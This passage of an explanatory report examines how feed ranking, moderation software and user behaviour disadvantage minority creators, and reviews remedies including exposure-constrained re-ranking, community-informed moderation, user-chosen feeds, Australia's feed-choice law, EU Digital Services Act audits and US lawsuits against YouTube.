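The example assumes that everyone sees the same feed, and personalisation could reduce the loss. It also covers only one round, and the loss could grow in later ones.

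In an experiment, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) found a similar magnification, reported in *Automating Automaticity*. They asked 753 white men to choose films recommended by strangers, whose names the researchers had assigned at random. The men showed no statistically significant preference for recommendations from other white men. Yet an algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked those recommendations 3.3 places higher than the rest, and one trained on unhurried choices ranked them 1.9 places higher. Each person's choice depends on many things that are missing from the algorithm's data. Averaging over many choices removes most of the resulting noise, so a slight preference accounts for more of the remaining variation, and sorting turns it into a difference in rank.

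### What three tests would reveal

Researchers who knew nothing about the causes in this example would reach different conclusions depending on the test they ran.

| Test | Result in the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the group label on a profile | No change | Proxies, viewers' behaviour and past losses |
| Show posts in random order | Minority posts get 20% of the places and 17% of the clicks | Why viewers click less often |
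| Compare with a chronological feed | Minority posts get 20% of the places, if both groups post and are followed equally | Whether the platform caused any difference in posting or followers |

The swap test, like the experiment with language-model agents on X, can provide good evidence against direct use of the label but not against the other routes.

Random ranking is the most informative of the three because it gives every post the same chance of being shown. Comparing it with the normal feed shows how much of the disparity comes from viewers and how much from the ranking. Researchers could also hide the authors' names from some viewers. If the gap in clicks disappeared for them, viewers had been reacting to the author. If it remained, they were probably reacting to the subject or style.

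A chronological feed is easier to study, since several platforms offer one, but it reflects who already follows whom. If minority creators had half as many followers each, their share of views in a chronological feed would already be about 11%. Researchers who found a share of 4% in the algorithmic feed would attribute only the drop from 11% to 4% to the algorithm, even if the platform's friend suggestions had helped create the difference in followers. Algorithmic feeds also add posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of adding those posts.

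### Users' choices and the platform's choice

Facebook has argued that its feed mainly reflects what users do. Clegg (2021), then the company's vice president of global affairs, described ranking in *You and the Algorithm* as a partnership between people and algorithms, and said the feed consists mostly of posts from friends, pages and groups that users have chosen. The argument is a good one because a platform learns what people want largely from what they do, and one that disregarded their clicks would keep showing them posts they had ignored. In the example above, the minority would get fewer clicks even without ranking.

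The company's researchers offered evidence for this position in a study of political news. Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015) reports that the algorithm filtered out 5% of the opposing side's stories that conservatives would have seen and 8% of those that liberals would have seen. According to The Society Pages, users' choices then reduced clicks on such stories by 17% for conservatives and 6% for liberals, and the researchers concluded that individual choice mattered more. For liberals, however, the algorithm had the larger effect. Because the study examined political views rather than ethnicity or disability, it cannot show how the two effects compare for minority creators.

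The opposing position is that a company that chooses to optimise engagement is responsible for the results. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that platforms use recommenders to predict clicks in the hope of identifying users' preferences, although people can click mindlessly. If so, a feed based on users' clicks may not reflect what they want.

Agan and colleagues asked 662 Facebook users in the United States how much they wanted to see each of the personal posts among the first 60 items in their feeds. Among posts that a user wanted to see equally, Facebook ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average than those by other friends. In India, where 200 users took part and the groups were Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. Users' stated preferences mostly showed no significant favouritism toward their own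 group.

Facebook's friend suggestions, by contrast, showed no detectable difference in either country. Agan and colleagues attribute this to the behaviour each algorithm learns from, because people scroll through posts quickly but think more carefully about whom to add as a friend. In another of their experiments, 981 people choosing films favoured recommenders from their own group by 1.4 percentage points, and by 3.1 points when hurried. If they are right, a company can affect how much prejudice its software learns by choosing which user actions it learns from.

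The two Facebook algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The effect on the feed is also modest. Under the earlier exposure formula, a post in fifth place loses about 9% of its attention when it drops 1.19 places, and a post in thirtieth place loses about 1%. The effect applies when members of any group see outsiders' posts, but minority creators lose more because most of their potential viewers are outsiders.

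Users also added to the bias. Friends of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten Facebook showed them and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. By these figures, the feed raised the own-race share by about 6 percentage points, and users' behaviour raised it by another 9. However, the 59.9% figure comes from only 104 people, and the feed presumably added its 6 points because its algorithm had learned from earlier behaviour of the same kind.

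This suggests that users start much of the disparity, but the platform is still responsible for the part that ranking adds, especially when it could avoid that part and lose few clicks. In the click example, a feed that ranked by quality would show all 250 strong posts and 50 average ones. Minority creators would get 60 places instead of 11, and the feed would get 16,900 clicks instead of 17,000, a loss of 0.6%. A real platform does not know that the posts are equally good, so it would have to find out, for instance by asking users. Singh and Joachims also argue on free speech grounds that the freedom to publish is worth less if a ranking keeps speakers from listeners who would welcome them.

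The case for simply following users' choices is strongest where people cannot use a post, such as a video in a language they don't speak. Few people would want a platform to show them such a post for the sake of equality.

### Why complaints and null results can both be right

A user who reports losing reach and a researcher who finds no effect may be describing different stages of the same process. *LinkedOut?* (Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill, 2024) shows how this can happen. In its experiment with fictitious LinkedIn profiles, where only the photographs indicated race, users accepted 26% of connection requests from white profiles and 23% of those from Black profiles.

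The researchers then swapped half of the photographs, which gave Black and white profiles equivalent networks, and asked the new contacts for career advice. They found no racial gap in replies, and the estimate was precise. Black users can still get fewer replies overall because fewer people accept their connection requests, a disparity that a study of the second stage alone would not detect. If 1,000 requests bring a white user 260 contacts and a Black user 230, and a fifth of those contacts reply to a message, the white user gets 52 replies and the Black user 46.

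Studies can also differ in whom they cover and which attributes they examine. The X experiment varied viewers' age, gender and location, while the blind TikTok users mostly described what happened to their own videos and comments. A null result in the X experiment is not evidence against the blind users' accounts. Interviews can also uncover a serious problem that affects one user in a thousand, which would barely change the average in a swap test.

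### Adjusting for past popularity

Researchers often compare creators who have the same number of followers, so that they don't mistake differences in popularity for bias in the feed. This makes sense unless discrimination caused those differences. Suppose two creators are equally good, but the feed ranks one lower for a year, after which that creator has 600 followers and the other has 1,000. If the feed now gives each of them one view for every two followers, they get 300 and 500 views. Researchers who adjust for followers would find no gap, although the first creator gets 40% fewer views.

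Bohren, Hull and Imas call this the "bad control" problem, and they demonstrated it in an experiment with hiring managers. When résumés differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white, the ratings differed little. Other résumés with Black names also listed less work experience, based on what an earlier study implied Black applicants would have after discrimination in entry-level hiring. Managers rated these about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the résumés with white names, even though the researchers had told them why the experience differed. Adjusting for experience would have hidden most of the gap.

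Leaving popularity out can be just as misleading, because followers also reflect skill and effort. Bohren, Hull and Imas therefore ask researchers to state what they mean by "equally qualified". Comparing creators with equal followings tests whether today's feed treats them alike. To measure how much a group has lost overall, researchers would compare creators whose posts are equally good. On Bluesky, where Wang and Singhal linked a post's rank to its author's past exposure, adjusting for that exposure could remove much of any accumulated group difference from the results.

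Adjusting for users' past evaluations can reverse a result. In *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019) posted content on a large online platform from accounts to which they had randomly assigned a gender and a history of evaluations. Users discriminated against women with no history but favoured women over men after a series of good evaluations. A study limited to well-rated accounts would have found an advantage for women and missed the discrimination against women who were new to the platform.

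### Effects over time

That reversal also shows that an early disadvantage does not always grow, though it did on an online teaching platform that Zhang, Cao and colleagues studied in *Evolution of Discrimination on Online Platforms*. In their first week, Black teachers got 30.2% fewer bookings than white teachers. Over twelve weeks, the gap widened by 1,007%, from about 0.1 bookings a day to about 1.2.

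The study's online appendix shows that about three quarters of the increase came from repeat bookings, although the racial gap in the chance that a student would rebook did not widen. Black teachers had fewer past students who could return, so the increase could happen without students becoming more prejudiced. The number of completed classes shown on Black teachers' profiles also grew more slowly. Star ratings could not make up for this because over 98% of rated classes in both groups got five stars.

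The researchers did not randomly assign teachers' race, so differences they did not measure could explain part of the first-week gap. They calculate that to explain all of it, those differences would have to be over six times as strongly related to bookings as all the measured characteristics, including pay, experience and interview scores. The study is strong evidence that small early losses can accumulate on a platform, but it does not show that a ranking algorithm caused them, and twelve weeks is too short to establish lasting marginalisation.

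Testing whether a lack of early exposure causes the gap between minority creators and others would take a long randomised study, and nobody appears to have published one for minority creators. A platform could guarantee the same number of first-month views to a random selection of new creators from each group, then track everyone for a year or more, including those who stop posting. If the gap closed among the selected creators and stayed closed, a lack of early exposure would be a major cause. If it reopened, viewers or the ranking system would be recreating it.

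The people in the two arms of such a trial would affect each other, a problem that Pappalardo and colleagues describe for recommender experiments in general. Some of the extra views for one group of creators would be taken from the rest, which would exaggerate the benefit. Randomising separate regions or language communities instead of individual creators would reduce this problem, but it would require far more creators and the platform's cooperation.

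## Remedies in ranking, moderation and law

A platform can direct more attention to a group without knowing why that group gets less. It can change how it ranks content, retrain its moderation software or let users choose a different feed, and governments can require some of these steps. Few of these remedies have been properly tested on a live platform, and even fewer have been tested with minority creators.

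### Re-ranking under an exposure constraint

The simplest remedy changes the ranking but not the relevance scores. The platform sets a minimum exposure for a group, then picks the ranking that meets it with the least loss of relevance.

In the earlier example of six job applicants, the women's average exposure was 55% of the men's. If the platform requires at least 70%, the smallest change that meets the requirement is moving one woman from fourth place to second.

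| Rank | Exposure | Original order | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Man, 0.80 | Man, 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.63 | Man, 0.79 | Woman, 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Man, 0.78 | Man, 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.43 | Woman, 0.77 | Man, 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.39 | Woman, 0.76 | Woman, 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.36 | Woman, 0.75 | Woman, 0.75 |

The women's average exposure rises from 0.39 to 0.46 and the men's falls from 0.71 to 0.64, so the women now get 71% as much exposure as the men. The sum of each applicant's relevance multiplied by their exposure falls from 2.581 to 2.578, or by about 0.1%. The loss is small because the applicants are almost equally suitable. If the women's relevance scores were 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38, the same move would reduce the sum by 3.6%.

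LinkedIn introduced a related rule in Recruiter, the search tool that companies use to find candidates. Its engineers reported in 2019 that the software kept the mix of men and women near the top of a list close to the mix among everyone who matched the search. In a live test, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no significant harm to LinkedIn's business measures, and the company extended the system to all Recruiter users. This is good evidence that re-ranking can work without hurting the business. But the rule covered only gender, and it changed whom recruiters saw, not necessarily whom they hired.

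Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021) studied how fair ranking affects hiring by asking people to make simulated hiring decisions with data from TaskRabbit. Fair ranking generally raised the selection rate of under-represented candidates, but the benefit depended heavily on the job and on the candidates' profiles. For example, an employer who doesn't want a woman to move furniture can still pass over her when she is ranked higher.

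In 2023, Pinterest's engineers described a system that diversifies beauty and fashion pictures by the skin tone of the people in them. It works in search, in related products and in the feed for new users. In live experiments it made the results significantly more diverse, while engagement stayed the same or improved. A dark-skinned user looking for make-up ideas probably benefits. Creators of colour may not, because the system goes by the skin tone of the person pictured, and a white-owned brand can post pictures of Black models.

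It is unclear whether either system still runs in the form its engineers described.

Re-ranking can also produce unfair results if the platform has to guess who belongs to which group. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) fed inferred demographic labels to fair-ranking algorithms and found that errors in the labels could make the rankings unfair. They advise against using inferred labels unless they are extremely accurate, a standard that the surname-and-address method does not meet for Black Americans. Meta's correction for housing advertisements also showed that a system can equalise its reach across two groups partly by reaching fewer people.

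### Repairing moderation software

When a classifier has learned from biased labels, developers can try to correct either the labels or the model. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared these approaches for posts in African American English. Existing methods of removing bias during training had limited success. Relabelling the data to account for dialect worked better, even though software generated the new labels. The study used recorded posts, so it remains unknown how many wrongful removals relabelling would prevent on a platform.

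Another approach is to change who labels the data. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) recruited raters who identified as African American or LGBTQ, along with a comparison group, and found that raters' identity significantly affected their judgements of comments about identity. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) developed a classifier that predicts how a chosen "jury" of annotators would vote. When moderation practitioners chose the juries, the more diverse membership changed 14% of the decisions. Neither study shows which annotators are the right choice. Members of a community can also disagree, as they did over the n-word in the study of reclaimed slurs. In that study, adding definitions to the prompt helped some models and not others.

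Appeals correct mistakes only for the users who file them. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts from each of two groups and restores 80% of the posts that are appealed. If majority users appeal half of their removals, they get 40 posts back. If minority users appeal only a quarter of theirs because they expect to lose, they get 20 back. The process creates a gap between the groups even though it treats every appeal alike. Appeals don't necessarily improve trust either. In a large online experiment by Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), none of the appeal designs tested made automated moderation seem fairer to participants than it did with no appeal.

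#### Mod-Guide

Better labels and appeals do little about remarks that outsiders don't recognise as insulting. Das and colleagues' tool, Mod-Guide, supplies a language model with explanations written by people from the affected communities. In late 2024, 11 Hindu participants and 11 from the Chakma, Bangladesh's largest Indigenous minority, spent a month sharing posts that they found insensitive but that majority users or moderators had often dismissed as harmless. They collected 132 examples and explained what was wrong with them, drawing on scripture, human-rights documents and their own lives.

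When a user enters a text, the software searches this collection for the most similar passages and gives them to GPT-4 along with the text. GPT-4 then writes feedback in Bengali, in a role such as teacher, mediator or judge, and may suggest a more respectful wording. The community can add explanations without retraining the model.

The community's explanations sometimes changed GPT-4's assessment of a post. One post told people who wanted the army to leave the hills, where many Chakma live, that they had no idea how little they knew. Without the explanations, GPT-4 judged it neither hurtful nor insensitive. With them, it called the post dismissive, which an expert on Indigenous issues considered more accurate. In another case, GPT-4 overlooked a vulgar insult to Indigenous women both with and without the explanations.

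The evaluation was small. Two experts, one from each community, checked responses to ten posts, and 15 users picked the feedback they found most useful. But the users chose among the five roles, so their answers do not show that the community's explanations made the feedback more useful. The test posts came from the collection itself, so the software could look up the explanation of the post it was judging. Because participants had considered all of these posts insensitive, the test could not measure how often Mod-Guide would flag a harmless one. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the collection and the groups of evaluators were small, and they report no trial on a live platform.

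The reworded reporting guidelines described earlier have somewhat better evidence, from an experiment, but it also doesn't show that a platform removed fewer posts about racism.

### Feeds that users choose

A chronological feed orders posts by time instead of by a ranking model's scores. In an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting users chronological feeds for three months. On Facebook, these users saw less uncivil content and fewer slurs, which should help minority users targeted by abuse. On both Facebook and Instagram, users with chronological feeds saw more posts from untrustworthy sources and spent much less time there.

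Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said engagement declines on chronological feeds, and suggests that this may be good for society. A researcher quoted in SBS News' *Should adults opt in to switch off their social media algorithm* also cites a good deal of research showing that people spend less time on platforms with such feeds.

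People spend less time on a chronological feed, so creators get fewer views overall. Suppose an algorithmic feed shows a user 1,000 posts a week, 4% of them by minority creators, and a chronological feed shows 700, 5% of them by minority creators. Minority creators' share of views rises, but their total falls from 40 to 35. A feed limited to followed accounts also doesn't help creators who have few followers yet, and it favours people who post often. No published experiment appears to have measured how switching to a chronological feed affects minority creators. A creator with loyal followers and a hostile wider audience might gain from the switch, while a newcomer would probably lose.

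Rudy Fraser used Bluesky's custom feeds to start Blacksky, which offers feeds and moderation for Black users. A minority can set its own rules this way without persuading the company. The arrangement may separate the group from other users, since outsiders see such a feed only if they choose it. The study of identical Bluesky posts suggests that independent feeds can also favor insiders.

#### Australia's law

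Australia has made the choice of feed a legal requirement. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), a September media release, announced that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed of either personalised recommendations or the friends and creators they follow. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on November 25, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

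Australia's plan is weaker than the switch to chronological defaults that some coverage, including Hutchinson's article, described. The Greens and safety campaigners wanted every feed to be non-algorithmic until the user turned the algorithm on, but the draft did not require this, The Nightly's *Social media laws* reports. Most experts would also have preferred algorithms to be off by default, according to Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. The final law gives users a right to opt out, writes Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*. The government's release does not mention the order of posts, so a platform might still be able to rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement.

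The Australian law has a 12-month transition, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), so its effects can't be measured yet. Researchers could record minority creators' reach during the transition and again after the default changes, comparing Australian audiences with audiences in a country where the default stayed the same.

### Users who act together

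Some users try to correct the algorithm themselves by liking and commenting on posts they believe it suppresses. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what others would see.

Fedorova and colleagues use game theory to ask when this could work. They model a recommender that predicts ratings from the strongest patterns in its data and discards the weaker ones, with strength measured by a pattern's singular value. If nine people each give the same popular book a rating of 1, their pattern has a strength of √9 = 3. If four other people do the same for a niche book, theirs has a strength of √4 = 2. A recommender that keeps only patterns stronger than 2.5 will discard the second group's pattern and may offer them the popular book.

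Majority users can make a minority's taste easier for a recommender system to detect by rating niche items more highly than they really like them. The boost has to be large enough for the system to detect that taste, but if it is too large, the system classifies the helpers as niche readers and gives them worse recommendations. Within these limits, recommendations improve for some users and get worse for nobody. A platform that seeks engagement also benefits, because this form of protest adds clicks.

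Fedorova and colleagues then simulated a campaign with reading histories from the book site Goodreads. They took readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books and had 80% of them add one of ten niche books to their shelves, along with earlier books by some of the same authors. A small language model trained on the altered histories gave the targeted niche readers much better recommendations, with hardly any loss of overall accuracy.

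Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers. The researchers also chose the authors because they were niche, not because they belonged to a minority, and they did not test the strategy on a live platform. A hostile group could also use coordinated ratings to push a minority author down.

### The EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce them. Non-discrimination is one of those rights, so platforms have a legal reason to check whether their ranking disadvantages an ethnic minority. Platforms carry out these assessments themselves, but an independent auditor checks their compliance every year and reports to the European Commission,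 which can impose fines.

The Act also requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or reduce its visibility, and to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

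With internal data, researchers could find out things that outsiders have had to guess, such as how many people had a chance to see a post and how the system scored it. But if the platform never recorded creators' ethnicity, researchers would still face the measurement problems described earlier.

#### What the auditors tested

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) analysed the first official audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. It compared how the accounting firms EY and KPMG checked three rules about algorithms.

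| Platform and auditor | Users' control over recommendations | Ban on profiled advertising to minors | Ban on targeting by sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Inspected recommendations before and after changing the settings | Reported reasonable accuracy in separating minors from adults, without figures | Found that advertisers could not select sensitive categories |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Accepted users' stated ages | Noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for their data |
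| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period | Gave no opinion on the protection of minors because of an EU investigation | Tested whether software blocked forbidden keywords |

Most of these checks show that a control exists but not what the algorithm does. For example, an advertiser who cannot select "Muslim" may still reach much the same audience through permitted interests. Platforms' own explanations are a poor substitute for testing. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts, although those accounts had never commented.

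The conclusions also gave auditors little reason to be frank. KPMG acknowledged the limits of its evidence and reached a negative conclusion, while EY reached a positive one about YouTube without giving statistics to support its claims. This pattern is worrying because platforms pay their auditors, but four reports are a small sample and their confidential annexes may contain more detail.

None of the three rules covers whether a platform treats one group of creators worse than another, so the analysis does not show how auditors handled discrimination in the wider risk assessments. But it suggests that auditors would struggle to detect discrimination with their usual methods, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers.

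Researchers can test a platform's behaviour directly with sock-puppet accounts. For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days, with one account in each pair posing as a minor and the other as an adult with the same interests. TikTok appeared to comply with the Digital Services Act's ban on profiling minors for formal advertisements. But promotional posts by influencers and brands closely matched the minors' interests, and the Act doesn't count these as advertisements unless someone pays the platform to promote them. The Act's ban on targeting advertisements by ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation relies on the same definition, so it has the same gap.

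### Creators' lawsuits against YouTube

American creators have no comparable right to an audit, and two groups sued instead. In 2019, LGBTQ creators sued YouTube and its owner, Google, in California, alleging that the software restricted their videos and took away their advertising income because they were LGBTQ. A judge dismissed their constitutional claim in January 2021 because the First Amendment restrains the government, and YouTube is a private company. Later versions of the suit also failed, partly because Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects websites from most claims over their decisions about what to publish.

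Black creators filed a similar suit in 2020, and Hispanic creators later joined it. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed it in August 2023. He accepted that an algorithm could discriminate by race, but found that the creators' comparison of a small selection of videos did not make it plausible that YouTube's algorithm did so.

Neither case reached a trial, so no court examined the algorithm. The outcomes are evidence about American law, not about whether YouTube's algorithm was biased. Creators needed good evidence of bias for their cases to proceed, but the company held most of it. The EU's data-access rules could ease this difficulty.

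Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that Australia's new law gives users a right to claim damages for harm. This right may help people whom a platform fails to protect from abuse. It may do little for creators whose posts are suppressed, because the harms the government listed in September concerned what users see and addictive design, not how many people see a user's posts.

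### Objections and replies

Critics of the Australian law mostly object on grounds of free expression. ABC News quotes the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, who called it a "blank check for political censorship". It also quotes the US ambassador, David Brat, who expects vague definitions and fines of up to 5% of global revenue to make platforms censor lawful speech. Minority users have particular reason to take this concern seriously, because a company that fears fines may lower its removal threshold, which would make over-moderation worse.

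The objection is much weaker against letting users choose their feed, which removes nothing. Required re-ranking falls in between. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed as protected expression, though it left open the case of feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. A US law that set exposure quotas would therefore probably face a constitutional challenge, but a company that adopted quotas voluntarily would not face that challenge.

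Brat argues that the law imposes disproportionate costs on American companies. Audits and risk assessments are expensive, which is a good reason to reserve the heaviest duties for the largest platforms, as the EU does. The LinkedIn and Pinterest results suggest that re-ranking need not cost much. Chronological feeds are more expensive for companies that sell advertising, but if people leave sooner when they control their own feed, they may not have wanted to spend some of that lost time on the platform.

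The privacy objection applies more to some remedies than to others. An audit can use a sample of volunteers, but re-ranking by group requires a label for every creator, including those who would be in danger if it leaked. A platform could avoid such labels by guaranteeing every newcomer some early views or by showing a few posts at random. This would also benefit newcomers from the majority, so the platform would have to provide more of this exposure to help a minority as much as re-ranking by group would.

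Re-ranking also treats people differently because of their group. In the example above, the man with a score of 0.79 drops to third place behind a woman with 0.77, and he can reasonably complain that he did nothing wrong. One reply is that his lead may be due to a few employers' prejudice. That is persuasive when there is independent evidence of prejudice, but much less so otherwise. Some governments are also moving away from judging systems by unequal outcomes. In April 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Correcting biased labels, or ranking by what users say they want instead of what they click, avoids the man's complaint because everyone's score is calculated in the same way.
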